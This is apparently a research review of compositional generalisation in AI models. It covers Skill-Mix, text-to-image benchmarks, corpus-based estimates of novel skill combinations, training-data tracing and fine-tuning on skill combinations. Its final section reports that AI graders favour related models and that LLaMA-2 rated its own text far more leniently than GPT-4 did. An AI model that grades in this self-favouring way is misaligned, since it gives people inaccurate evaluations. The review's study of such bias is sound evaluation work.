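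In a wider check on 350 images, GPT-4o's marks matched the majority human mark 81% of the time, nearly as often as the human raters agreed with one another (85%). However, the raters were much more lenient than GPT-4o on the most complicated images.

Wu and colleagues tested eight image models with 300 descriptions for each k. Princeton University's *A Compositional Benchmark for Evaluating Text-to-Image Models*, the project's website, lists the share of images that contained everything requested. These are the best model, the runner-up and the weakest:

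| Image model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | .83 | .61 | .50 | .27 | .17 | .11 | .08 |
| Playground v2.5 | .70 | .46 | .22 | .10 | .07 | .02 | .00 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | .52 | .23 | .08 | .03 | .01 | .00 | .00 |

DALL-E 3's score falls faster than it would if every addition had the same independent chance of success. If it always drew the first object and had an 83% chance of getting each addition right, it would get everything right 27% of the time with seven additions, but its actual score was 8%. The mix of concepts may explain some of the difference. With one addition, DALL-E 3 got colours and styles right every time but spatial relationships only 61% of the time. The sampling rules allow at most one style per picture but don't limit spatial relationships, so harder concepts may become more common as the number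 of additions grows.

Concepts also interfere with each other. Wi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Correlation-Weighted Multi-Reward Optimization for Compositional Generation*, generated ten images from each description and found pairs of concepts in which getting one right made the other less likely to be right. In one example, pushing a model to get a grey colour right often made it leave out a spider or some hammers. Such conflicts became more common as k grew, and giving the conflicting concepts extra weight in training raised the full-mark rate. Skills in Skill-Mix could conflict in the same way, since a fully stated modus ponens can use up most of the available sentences.

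Wu and colleagues suspect that the training data partly explain these results. In a sample of 882 image captions from LAION, a large collection that developers often train on, the average caption contained concepts from 2.75 of the eight categories, and none contained more than six. Colours appeared in 476 captions and spatial relationships in only 20, which roughly matches what was easy and hard for the models. This is only a correlation, since nobody retrained a model on richer captions to see whether its score improved.

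More recent image models have much higher published scores, but under easier conditions. Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation*, report that with seven additions, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 got everything right 51% of the time and the open model Qwen-Image 50%. For each description, though, GPT-Image-1 made 12 images and Qwen-Image 16, and another model picked the best one for grading. If DALL-E 3's 8% chance applied independently to every attempt, at least one of 12 images would be right 63% of the time. Attempts at the same description are surely not independent, so DALL-E 3 would do worse in practice, but the extra attempts could still account for much of the apparent progress since 2024.

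Jaiswal and colleagues then used the same number of image-making steps differently. A second model checked each picture for errors and directed an editing program to fix them. With seven additions, this raised Qwen-Image's rate from 50% to 64%, and running two of these chains in parallel raised it to 67%.

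## Could the models have seen these combinations in their training data?

OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-4 was trained on, so outsiders cannot check whether its training data contained a text with a given set of skills. Yu and colleagues instead used the open corpus RedPajama to estimate the maximum number of matching texts a large web corpus could contain, and compared this with the number of combinations GPT-4 can handle. If GPT-4 succeeds on more combinations than the corpus contains, some of those combinations must be new to it.

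### An upper limit on matching texts

The estimate covers the hardest version of the test, with its 84 uncommon skills, and needs three numbers.

- **Sentences in the corpus.** A program split a sample of one billion tokens into almost 39 million sentences. RedPajama has 1,200 times as many tokens, which makes about 47 billion sentences. Yu and colleagues rounded this up to 50 billion.
- **Average frequency of a skill.** They drew random three-sentence texts from the corpus, paired each with a random skill and asked GPT-4 25 times whether the text illustrated it, taking the majority answer. After more than 2,000 such checks, they put the average frequency at no more than 0.0144 (about one text in 70), with 95% confidence.
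- **Average frequency of a topic.** More than 8,000 checks of the same kind gave an upper limit of 0.0022, or about one text in 450.

Call these numbers L, p_s and p_t. If skills and topics occur independently of one another, the chance that a random text shows k particular skills and is about a particular topic is the product of their frequencies. A text can start at any sentence, so there are about L texts, and the expected number that match an average combination is at most

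$$p_s^{\,k}\; p_t\; L$$

With five skills, the chance is 0.0144⁵, or about 6 in ten billion. Requiring the right topic as well lowers it to about 1.4 in a trillion. Multiplying by 50 billion texts gives 0.068 matching texts per combination, so the corpus contains at most about one matching text for every 15 combinations. With six skills, the result is 0.001, or one text for every thousand combinations.

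Treating all skills as equally common gives the largest possible total, because differences in frequency only lower it. For example, two skills with frequencies of 1% and 3% occur together in 0.03% of texts, while two skills at the average frequency of 2% occur together in 0.04%.

### The factor of 3/2

The 84 skills and 100 topics allow about 3.1 billion combinations of five skills and a topic. At 0.068 texts per combination, RedPajama contains at most 210 million matching texts. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of the combinations in its sample, which suggests it could handle about 370 million of the 3.1 billion.

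In the worst case for GPT-4, every matching text in the corpus shows a different combination, and GPT-4 succeeds on all of them. Those combinations account for 210 million of its successes. The other 160 million, or 43%, must be on combinations that the corpus does not contain.

Yu and colleagues set a slightly lower bar, which is that more than a third of the correct answers must be new. The combinations in the corpus can then account for less than two thirds of GPT-4's successes. If α is its full-mark rate, this means

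$$p_s^{\,k}\, p_t\, L < \tfrac{2}{3}\,\alpha \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha > \tfrac{3}{2}\; p_s^{\,k}\, p_t\, L$$

The threshold is about .10 with five skills and .0015 with six. GPT-4 passed both, scoring .12 and .08. By the same worst-case reasoning, almost 99% of its correct answers with six skills were new.

The method cannot show that a model has produced new combinations of fewer than five skills. With four, the corpus could contain 4.7 matching texts per combination, so even a perfect score would not rule out that the model had seen them all in training. This limit is partly why Yu and colleagues found no similar evidence for any other model. On the hardest version, GPT-3.5-turbo and Xwin-LM were the only other models with results for five skills, and neither earned full marks on any combination. A weaker model may well produce new combinations of three skills, but this calculation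 could not detect it.

### How much error can the estimate absorb?

GPT-4's six-skill result is much more secure than its five-skill result. Its score with six skills is 54 times the threshold, while its score with five is 17% above it. The skill frequency matters most because the formula raises it to the fifth or sixth power. The five-skill claim would fail if the true average frequency were 0.0149 instead of 0.0144, while the six-skill claim would hold until the average reached about 0.028.

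RedPajama is also only a stand-in for GPT-4's training data. LLaMA-2, a weaker model, was trained on two trillion tokens, while RedPajama has 1.2 trillion. If GPT-4's corpus was only as large as LLaMA-2's and had the same mix of text as RedPajama, the five-skill threshold would rise to .17, and GPT-4's score would fall below it. A corpus ten times the size of RedPajama would raise the threshold above 1, the maximum score. The six-skill threshold would then be .015, still well below GPT-4's score of .08.

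Text length is a less obvious problem. Yu and colleagues measured frequencies in three-sentence texts, but an answer may have four sentences when k is 5, and five when k is 6. Longer texts have more room for each skill. If frequencies grow in proportion to length, each skill and topic frequency is a third higher for k = 5 and two thirds higher for k = 6. The expected number of matching texts depends on the product of these frequencies, so it rises almost sixfold with five skills and 36-fold with six.

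| Assumption | k = 5: texts per combination | k = 5: threshold (GPT-4 scored .12) | k = 6: texts per combination | k = 6: threshold (GPT-4 scored .08) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | .068 | .10 | .001 | .0015 |
| Corpus ten times larger | .68 | 1.02 | .010 | .015 |
| Frequencies scaled to answer length | .38 | .57 | .035 | .053 |
| Both changes | 3.8 | 5.7 | .35 | .53 |

The five-skill claim fails under either change. The six-skill claim holds under each change alone, though only narrowly for length, and fails under both together. Scaling the topic frequency is probably too harsh, because a sentence about beekeeping is usually followed by another, but leaving the topic out of the adjustment does not change which claims hold.

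### Do skills cluster?

I find this the hardest assumption to defend, or rather, the formula does most of its work through it.

The formula multiplies the frequencies, which assumes that a text containing one skill is no more likely than any other text to contain a second. Yu and colleagues say they verified this for pairs of skills, but they give no figures. They also say that checking larger sets would have required too much computation.

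Checking only pairs of skills can miss much larger departures from independence in bigger sets. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of texts, such as speeches and opinion columns, use every skill five times as often as the average text does. Pairs of skills would then occur only 16% more often than independence predicts, but sets of five would occur 32 times as often and sets of six 157 times as often. That alone would be enough to defeat the six-skill claim. Skills could also occur together less often than independence predicts, because a short text has room for only a few skills, and philosophy textbooks and political speeches tend to use different ones. Without a count of larger sets, nobody knows which effect is stronger.

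### How many answers are behind the .12?

Falcon-180B-Chat's results give some support to the inference that the hardest version only filters the ordinary test's answers. Falcon answered 30 questions for each k. On the hardest version with two skills, it showed all the skills 25% of the time, by the measure that allows one fault. No whole number of successes out of 30 gives that rate (7 would be 23% and 8 would be 27%), but 5 out of 20 does, and 20 is close to the 21 or so questions that filtering should leave.

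GPT-4's .12 would then mean only about five successes, and one fewer would have put it at about the threshold of .10. The .08 with six skills probably means about three successes, so the true rate could be from about .02 to .22. That whole range is above the published threshold of .0015, but part of it is below the .053 threshold that allows for longer answers.

### Where the estimate is too cautious

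The calculation is also harder for GPT-4 to pass because Yu and colleagues used upper limits for the skill and topic frequencies, not best estimates. They do not report the raw counts, but about 20 hits in 2,000 checks would give their limit for skills, and 10 or 11 hits in 8,000 would give their limit for topics. The best estimates would then be about 0.010 for skills and 0.0013 for topics. Using these estimates would cut the expected number of five-skill texts per combination to about a tenth of the published figure, which would offset a tenfold larger corpus.

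Even so, the topic frequency may be too high. Yu and colleagues chose topics whose names and synonyms make up about one word in a million. Three sentences contain roughly 60 words, so only about 6 texts in 100,000 should mention a given topic by name, while the limit of 0.0022 equals 220 in 100,000. A text can be about gardening without using the word, but a gap this large suggests that GPT-4 used a loose standard when labeling texts as on topic.

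The worst case is also very unlikely. It treats every matching text as a different combination, although real texts would repeat the popular ones, and it assumes that GPT-4 succeeds on every combination in the corpus before it succeeds on any other. Both assumptions favour the view that GPT-4 only repeats what it has seen. If its successes were instead unrelated to what the corpus contains, and matching texts were scattered at random, then with .068 texts per combination the corpus would lack 93% of all combinations and 93% of those GPT-4 got right. Even a corpus ten times larger would lack about half. GPT-4 probably does better on familiar combinations, so the real share of its successes missing from the corpus should be lower than in this random case, but still above the worst case.

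When a change of assumptions defeats the claim, new combinations are no longer guaranteed, but GPT-4 may still have produced many of them. The evidence that it did is reasonably good with six skills and weak with five, and in both cases it depends on how strongly skills cluster.

### New combinations in familiar forms

A combination of skills can be new even if every part of the text is familiar. GPT-4 was asked to combine a metaphor, the fallacy of accident, spatial reasoning and self-serving bias in a text about sewing. Its answer describes a seamstress's dedication as "a dancing needle in life's thick fabric". The seamstress then argues that one misplaced stitch makes all seamstresses inept, lines up her patterns a finger's width from the seam, and blames her errors on bad lighting. Each skill has its own clause, and blaming the lighting is a stock excuse. The training data may contain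 no sewing text with these four skills, but a writer could assemble this one from familiar parts.

Conversely, a corpus might contain a text about sewing with the same four skills, and GPT-4 might still write one that shares no phrase or idea with it. The estimate only counts combinations, so researchers have to compare the text itself with the training data to measure how original the writing is.

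### Searching open corpora

Such comparisons have become practical for models whose developers publish their training data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) introduced a tool for the open OLMo models that finds every stretch of an answer appearing word for word in their trillions of tokens of training data, including the fine-tuning data. The tool is fast because its index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows, so a program can look up a phrase the way a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

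Exact searches can overstate or understate how much text matches the training data. *OLMoTrace* merges overlapping matches, but the merged passage may not occur anywhere in the corpus, according to *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026). That paper's tool, SimpleTrace, merges two matches only if the corpus contains the whole passage. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) explains that a count of exact matches is a minimum, because a curly quotation mark or a different line break is enough to make the search miss a copy. A count of zero can also mean that the index was offline.

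Whether a phrase is found in the training data depends largely on its length. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) used sequences of four to six tokens, because nearly all shorter ones occur in the training data and nearly all longer ones do not. Models rarely copy long passages in ordinary use. When the developers of *Mimir* (2026), a small language model, checked its answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts against about 141 million training documents, they found only two matches of 50 tokens or more. A Skill-Mix answer of several sentences would therefore almost certainly have no exact match, whether or not its combination of skills was new.

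The absence of an exact match also doesn't prove that a model had no source. For *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers took 1,000 passages that a model could complete word for word, removed every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model. The new model could still complete a significant fraction of them. Many of the memorised passages were software licences, which exist in many slightly different versions, so near-copies left in the data are a likely explanation.

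Searches by meaning can catch some of what exact searches miss. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a search tool that matches similar as well as identical words, flagged 36 benchmark questions that an exact search had not. Manual checks confirmed that several had close equivalents in the corpus. The results vary a lot between tests. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports many exact duplicates of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the training data of the Olmo 3 models, but none of MuSR, another reasoning test. That search covered only a sample of the pre-training data, so it could have missed duplicates.

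Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, searched the complete pre-training corpora of the small open models SmolLM and SmolLM2, with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each generated text, the search retrieves the 100 closest passages in the corpus, and a more precise program compares them with the text piece by piece. They then divide the similarity score by the typical score of human writing from outside the corpus. A result of 1 means that the model's text is about as close to the training data as a person's would be, and a higher result means that it is closer.

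When SmolLM continued a human-written document, it scored about 1. Both model families stayed closer to their training data when they had no document to continue. Instruction-tuned versions generally strayed further from the training data than versions with only pre-training, even when Davydov and colleagues counted only correct answers. This matters for Skill-Mix because all the models in the 2023 test were instruction-tuned. But larger SmolLM2 models stayed closer to the training data on these questions than smaller ones did, and GPT-4 is presumably far larger than any SmolLM2 model.

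The correctness filter was also fairly loose. One pre-trained model, asked what happens if you swallow gum, answered that it is not harmful and scored 4.88. Its instruction-tuned version warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51. Davydov and colleagues treat both answers as correct, although the reference answer is that the gum passes through. Some of the measured novelty may therefore come from mistakes.

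None of these searches looks for combinations of skills. The closest match to GPT-4's sewing text would probably be another passage about seamstresses, whether or not it contained a fallacy. A passage about carpentry that used the same four skills could rank far below it.

### Tasks with improbable answers

Researchers can also set tasks whose correct answers are very unlikely to occur in any corpus, which avoids the need to search one. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models without showing any examples. One task was to translate between two of these languages under about 15 rules. The ending "-qw" marks the past tense in one language and the future in the other, so a model that copies the endings gets the tenses wrong. Qwen3, an open model, sometimes matched the answer key exactly when it could reason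 before answering.

A harder task replaced most of the letters with numbers and punctuation. Qwen3's typical answer, with reasoning on, scored .65 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o came next with .06, and the OLMo and Llama models typically scored zero. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that surface patterns cannot fully explain what the successful models did, but that unfamiliar symbols make the task much harder.

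This is stronger evidence than GPT-4's five-skill score that models do more than rearrange familiar phrases, because it does not depend on estimating what an undisclosed training corpus contains. But it concerns a different ability, since a model can follow explicit rules for an invented language without having to find one natural situation in which five rhetorical and logical skills fit together.

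A direct test of the Skill-Mix claim would need a model that has open training data and can combine at least five skills, since a large corpus may already contain most combinations of four. Researchers could collect the corpus texts on a few topics and have a grader label the skills in each. They could then count the skill combinations instead of assuming that skills occur independently.

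## Does fine-tuning on two or three skills carry over to new skills and larger combinations?

Zhao and colleagues could not search the models' pre-training data, so they controlled the fine-tuning data instead. Both models, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, improved a great deal on combinations that the fine-tuning texts left out. On sets of three held-out skills, LLaMA-2's full-mark rate rose from .04 to .37 and Mistral's from .08 to .49. With five held-out skills, Mistral's rate reached .13, but LLaMA-2's reached only .02, which could easily be chance.

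### The fine-tuning texts

GPT-4 wrote the texts and also graded them, and Zhao and colleagues kept only those that earned full marks.

| Skills per text | Texts written | Texts kept | Share kept | Skills used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 5,000 | 4,077 | about 82% | all 101 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 6,277 | 63% | 53 training skills |
| 3 | 10,000 | 3,603 | 36% | 53 training skills |

The one-skill texts include about 40 examples of each skill, so both models were trained on the 48 held-out skills separately. Zhao and colleagues also split the 100 topics at random into 50 for fine-tuning, such as knitting and pirates, and 50 that appear only in the tests, such as beekeeping and submarines.

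In the table, 63% of GPT-4's two-skill texts and 36% of its three-skill texts earned full marks, which gives a rough idea of how often it succeeds in a single attempt. In the 2023 test, when Yu and colleagues gave no points for skills named in the text, the best of GPT-4's three attempts earned full marks on 91% of pairs and 63% of triples. The best-of-three rule probably explains much of the difference, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the 2023 test used all 101 skills.

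Because only the successful texts were kept, the student models also saw fewer examples of skill combinations that GPT-4 often failed to produce. If GPT-4 usually failed to fit a certain pair of skills into one sentence, the training data contained few or no examples of that pair.

### How the models were trained and tested

Each training example was a complete Skill-Mix exchange: the request with its definitions, GPT-4's first answer, the request to improve it, and the second answer. The student model processed all four parts as one text, but training adjusted its parameters only to predict the two answers. The training therefore covered revising a text as well as combining skills.

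Training ran for 4,000 steps of 64 examples each, or 256,000 examples, enough to go through the 13,957 texts about 18 times. The actual number of passes may be lower, because Zhao and colleagues mixed in web text and computer code to keep the models from losing their general abilities.

Zhao and colleagues tried several values for the number of training steps and the batch size (examples per step) on LLaMA-2 with the full set of texts. They picked the values that scored best on combinations of three training skills, then reused them for Mistral and for smaller sets of texts. They didn't use held-out skills to make this choice, so it gives no direct advantage on the held-out test, but it may slightly favour the full set of texts over the smaller ones.

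The researchers tested each model in three settings:

- **Training skills and topics.** The models had practised these skills in combination, but only two or three at a time.
- **Held-out skills and topics.** The models had practised each of these skills only on its own, and had practised none of the topics.
- **All skills and topics.** This setting includes combinations that mix the two groups of skills.

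Zhao and colleagues included the third setting because two logical skills might be easier to combine than a logical skill and a rhetorical one. Half of all possible pairs and three quarters of all triples mix the two groups.

### Results before and after fine-tuning

The table shows the models' full-mark rates before and after fine-tuning on all 13,957 texts. GPT-4 did the grading, but the gains were also large when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus regraded LLaMA-2's texts.

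| Student model and setting | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, training skills | .17 → .51 | .02 → .24 | .00 → .08 | .00 → .03 |
| LLaMA-2, held-out skills | .28 → .78 | .04 → .37 | .01 → .09 | .00 → .02 |
| LLaMA-2, all skills | .24 → .65 | .02 → .33 | .01 → .15 | .00 → .06 |
| Mistral, training skills | .18 → .66 | .05 → .34 | .01 → .18 | .00 → .05 |
| Mistral, held-out skills | .48 → .86 | .08 → .49 | .01 → .26 | .01 → .13 |
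| Mistral, all skills | .35 → .85 | .06 → .54 | .00 → .19 | .00 → .04 |

All 24 rates went up. Some of the improvement came from training on one-skill texts, especially for Mistral, but much of it appeared only when the models also trained on combinations.

Zhao and colleagues do not say how many combinations each score is based on. If it was 100, as in the 2023 test, the gains with two, three and four skills are too large to be explained by chance, but chance could explain most of the individual gains with five. For example, LLaMA-2's five-skill score of .02 on held-out skills would mean two successes, compared with none before fine-tuning. Together, the six five-skill results would amount to 33 successes in 600 combinations, up from one, so some of the improvement was almost certainly real.

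The skill fraction shows more progress on five skills. On held-out skills, the average number credited rose from 2.2 to 3.0 for LLaMA-2 and from 2.0 to 3.7 for Mistral. Some of that increase may come from following the rules on topic, sense and length better. But when the fine-tuned models missed full marks, the main cause was usually a missing skill. With three held-out skills, allowing one fault in topic, sense or length would raise LLaMA-2's full-marks rate only from .37 to .43.

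Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo under the same rule against naming skills. On the full set of skills, GPT-4 scored .91, .63, .45 and .24 when combining two to five, and GPT-3.5-turbo scored .43, .10, .01 and .00. The fine-tuned Mistral, with only 7 billion parameters, beat GPT-3.5-turbo at every k and came close to GPT-4 with two and three skills. With four skills, it succeeded less than half as often as GPT-4. The comparison favours Mistral because it had been fine-tuned on thousands of examples of this exact task, selected by the same grader.

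### Held-out skills gained about as much as training skills

Both models scored higher on the held-out skills than on the training skills before and after fine-tuning, even though they were fine-tuned only on combinations of the training skills. Before fine-tuning, Mistral's rate with two skills was .48 on held-out skills and .18 on training skills. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training skills, which are literary and rhetorical, are harder to combine, or that the models had learned to combine the other skills better during pre-training.

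The improvement therefore matters more than the final score. With three skills, LLaMA-2 gained 22 percentage points on training skills and 33 on held-out skills, but when starting rates differ, the odds of success (successes per failure) give a fairer comparison than percentage points. LLaMA-2's odds rose about 15-fold on training skills and 14-fold on held-out skills, while Mistral's rose about 10-fold and 11-fold. These ratios are rough because the models had only a handful of successes before fine-tuning, but they support Zhao and colleagues' statement that the two groups of skills improved at the same rate.

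There was no sign that mixing held-out skills with training skills made the task harder after fine-tuning. Rates on all skills were usually between the rates for the two separate groups, and sometimes above both. With four skills, for example, LLaMA-2 scored .15 on all skills, .08 on training skills and .09 on held-out skills.

### Which combinations had the models already practised?

The 53 training skills form 1,378 pairs and 23,426 triples. The 6,277 two-skill texts average about 4.6 examples per pair. If the pairs were chosen at random, these texts would miss about 1% of them (roughly 14). Each three-skill text also contains three pairs, which raises the average to more than 12 examples per pair. The training data therefore included almost every pair, except perhaps a few that GPT-4 could hardly ever combine.

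The texts cover a much smaller share of triples than of pairs. The 3,603 texts could cover at most 15% of triples, and probably cover about 14%, because random draws produce some repeats. These figures change little if there were 59 training skills, as the printed list suggests. There would then be 1,711 pairs, still nearly all covered, and 32,509 triples, of which the models would have seen at most 11%.

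Each result therefore tests a different kind of novelty:

| Test | What was new |
|---|---|
| Two training skills | Usually only the topic paired with those skills |
| Three training skills | The particular triple, in about 85% of cases |
| Four or five training skills | The size of the set |
| Two or three held-out skills | Any combination of these skills |
| Four or five held-out skills | Any combination of these skills, and the size of the set |

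The all-skills test mixes these cases. Only about one in seven of its possible triples consists entirely of training skills, and the models had practised about 2% of all its possible triples.

Memorised triples cannot explain all of the success with three training skills. A model that succeeded on every triple it had practised, and no others, would have a full-mark rate of about .15. LLaMA-2 scored .24 and Mistral .34, so at least some of their successes must have been on new triples, though LLaMA-2's margin is small enough that it could be due to chance. But .15 is a very high estimate of what memorisation could contribute, since it assumes that the model never fails on a familiar triple. LLaMA-2 failed on about half of the pairs of training skills, nearly all of which it had practised.

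The larger sets of training skills also contain smaller combinations that the model has practised. In a set of four, nearly all of the six pairs were practised, and there is an almost 50% chance that the set contains a practised triple. For a set of five, that chance is nearly 80%. A model could start from a practised pair or triple and add the remaining skills, but it can't do this with the held-out sets because they contain no practised combinations.

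### From pairs to triples

The models rarely succeeded with four or five skills, so those results provide little evidence about whether training on small sets carries over to larger ones. The clearest evidence comes from versions of the two models trained only on texts with one or two skills. Every set of three skills was larger than any they had trained on, and their success rates on these sets are high enough to compare.

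| Student model and setting, k = 3 | Original model | Texts with up to two skills | Texts with up to three skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, training skills | .02 | .12 | .24 |
| LLaMA-2, held-out skills | .04 | .25 | .37 |
| LLaMA-2, all skills | .02 | .17 | .33 |
| Mistral, training skills | .05 | .26 | .34 |
| Mistral, held-out skills | .08 | .37 | .49 |
| Mistral, all skills | .06 | .46 | .54 |

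Training on texts with only one or two skills produced about half or more of the total improvement in every row. The held-out rows are the most informative because these models had never practised combining those skills or using more than two skills in one text. This is good evidence that practice with small combinations of skills helps with slightly larger ones.

Going two skills beyond the fine-tuning texts was harder. After fine-tuning on texts with up to two skills, LLaMA-2 was tested on combinations of four and scored only .01 on training skills, .05 on held-out skills and .01 on all skills. Mistral scored .13, .17 and .16. Mistral was already stronger on almost every combination before fine-tuning, so the starting model seems to matter as well as the fine-tuning texts.

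One possible obstacle is the length of the training texts rather than the skills in them. One-skill and two-skill texts are both limited to one sentence, so every final answer in this smaller training set is a single sentence. A model that learned to write single sentences would struggle to fit in four skills, even though four-skill texts may have three sentences. Training on three-skill texts, which may have two sentences, could therefore help partly by teaching the model to write longer texts.

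### Are texts with more skills better training data?

The full set of texts beat the smaller one, but it was also larger. To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues drew 8,000 texts at random from the full set, including about 2,000 with three skills, and fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on those. They then compared this model with the one trained on all 10,354 one-skill and two-skill texts. These are the full-mark rates on all skills:

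| Fine-tuning texts | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,354 texts with one or two skills | .51 | .17 | .01 | .00 |
| 8,000 texts with one, two or three skills | .66 | .30 | .11 | .02 |
| All 13,957 texts | .65 | .33 | .15 | .06 |

The smaller but richer set did better at every k. It also did about as well as the full set with two and three skills, so the other 6,000 texts added little there. All three cases used the same number of training steps, so extra training does not explain the richer set's advantage.

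Fine-tuning on the richer set gave better results even on pairs, which is surprising because that set has only about 3,600 two-skill texts, compared with 6,277 in the other set. But each of its three-skill texts also demonstrates three pairs, so it contains about 9,800 examples of two skills together, roughly 50% more than the other set. The two sets contain similar numbers of individual skill demonstrations, about 15,700 and 16,600. Models therefore learn more per text from the richer set, but it is not clear that they learn more per example of two skills together.

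The three-skill texts are also allowed to be longer, which could explain some of the difference with three or more skills. Length doesn't as easily explain the advantage on pairs, where the limit is one sentence.

Zhao and colleagues ran this comparison once, only on LLaMA-2. In the main experiment, they report that adding three-skill texts helped both models more with four and five skills in every setting. Their scores show two exceptions, both with five skills and small enough to be due to chance. Mistral's score on training skills fell from .08 to .05, and LLaMA-2's score on held-out skills stayed at .02.

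Two later studies give similar evidence, though their skills are practical task abilities rather than literary devices. In *Think with Skills* (2026), a model completed 60% of the tasks in SkillsBench, a test for AI agents, after training on about 900 tasks that each required several skills. It completed 55% after training on a similar number of single-skill tasks. In *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) combined 4,000 one-skill instructions with 500 instructions for each combination size from two to six skills. Adding pairs brought the largest improvement, and adding larger combinations generally brought further gains.

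### Adding four-skill texts

Zhao and colleagues also added about 1,000 four-skill texts to the fine-tuning data and tested both models on five skills, this time without the common skills. The full-mark rates were as follows:

| Student model and fine-tuning texts | Training skills | Held-out skills | All skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, up to three skills | .03 | .02 | .03 |
| LLaMA-2, up to four skills | .16 | .05 | .06 |
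| Mistral, up to three skills | .00 | .03 | .03 |
| Mistral, up to four skills | .23 | .02 | .06 |

Here most of the benefit was limited to the skills the models had practised together. Mistral's rate on training skills rose by 23 points, while its rate on held-out skills hardly changed. This is the paper's clearest sign that carry-over to new skills has limits. However, if the researchers removed common skills by filtering their existing results, the evidence is thin, because each score probably rests on only a few dozen combinations.

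They used the same scores to ask whether the models went beyond their pre-training data. They estimated that a corpus of two trillion tokens, the size of LLaMA-2's, would contain about 11% of the combinations of five uncommon skills and a topic. Both models scored above that on training skills but not on held-out skills or all skills. Only Mistral also passed the stricter threshold that Yu and colleagues set for GPT-4, which is about 17% for a corpus of that size. Concluding from Mistral's score of .23 that it went beyond its pre-training data requires the same assumption about independent skills as the GPT-4 estimate. It also requires that Mistral's undisclosed corpus be no larger than LLaMA-2's.

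Zhao and colleagues expect that more four-skill texts will eventually raise both models above 11% on the other tests. They may be right about the test on all skills, where both models rose from .03 to .06, but the held-out scores give little reason to expect the same for held-out skills.

### One run and related skills

Zhao and colleagues trained each model once on each set of texts, because repeating the runs would have cost too much. Fine-tuning the same model twice can give different results, because the order of the examples and other random choices affect what it learns. They argue that their findings are robust because the trend is consistent. This argument is fairly convincing for the main results, since two models from different companies improved in all three settings. It is less convincing for the comparison of 8,000 and 10,354 texts, which has no second model to support it.

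The paper gives no error bars, on the mistaken grounds that they do not apply to scores based on a majority vote. Voting reduces the effect of an inconsistent grader, but the scores still depend on which combinations the researchers happened to draw and on the training run.

Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the training and held-out skills are "near relatives". They divided the skills by category to keep similar ones together, but some closely related skills were still split between the two groups. The fallacy of accident is a training skill, but it is defined in the list as occurring in a statistical syllogism, which is a held-out skill. Loaded questions are a training skill, but the presuppositions they contain are a held-out skill. False dichotomy and dilemma are also split, as are metaphor and synecdoche, a figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole.

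*Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025), which reused Zhao and colleagues' data, left logical skills out of its own tests because they overlapped too much with rhetorical ones. A model trained to combine loaded questions with other skills has already had some practice at combining presuppositions. A few such overlaps probably don't explain gains as large as those on the training skills, but they make the held-out test easier than a test of entirely new skills.

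Even the most distant skills on the list are ways of writing a short English text, and the models had practised each one separately. In other settings, carry-over can fail completely. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), small learned prompts for changing strings of digits worked well with the partners from their training but typically failed with held-out operations. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that their result extends beyond language skills. They warn that a model better at combining skills may also be better at producing harmful writing.

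## How reliable are the grades?

A Skill-Mix score depends heavily on which model grades it. In Yu and colleagues' test, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat earned full marks on 28% of two-skill combinations when GPT-4 graded it, and on 90% when it graded itself. The 90% figure comes from only 30 combinations, but chance cannot explain a gap that large.

The table compares the full-mark rates from the two graders, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, on the ordinary version of the test. Each cell lists GPT-4's rate first.

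| Student model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | .05 / .53 | .00 / .33 | .00 / .13 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | .22 / .63 | .05 / .33 | .02 / .33 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | .28 / .90 | .02 / .47 | .00 / .40 |
| Xwin-LM-70B | .42 / .83 | .22 / .67 | .09 / .43 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | .05 / .53 | .00 / .17 | .00 / .03 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | .16 / .60 | .02 / .37 | .01 / .30 |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | .27 / .53 | .00 / .30 | .03 / .03 |
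| GPT-3.5-turbo | .53 / .77 | .20 / .53 | .08 / .33 |
| GPT-4 | .94 / .90 | .68 / .87 | .52 / .57 |

LLaMA-2 gave higher marks than GPT-4 almost everywhere. Some of the difference may come from the prompts. The printed prompt for GPT-4 includes an example of each skill and an instruction to give marks in a table, while the LLaMA-2 prompt seems to include only definitions.

### Do graders favour their relatives?

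Yu and colleagues also noticed family bias, a grader's tendency to favour text from models related to it. In three-skill tests of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, GPT-4 gave Mistral the higher skill fraction (.36 against .25), but the LLaMA-2 grader gave LLaMA-2-7B-Chat .70 and Mistral .44. With four skills, the gap between the LLaMA-2 grader's scores widened, with .66 for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and .31 for Mistral.

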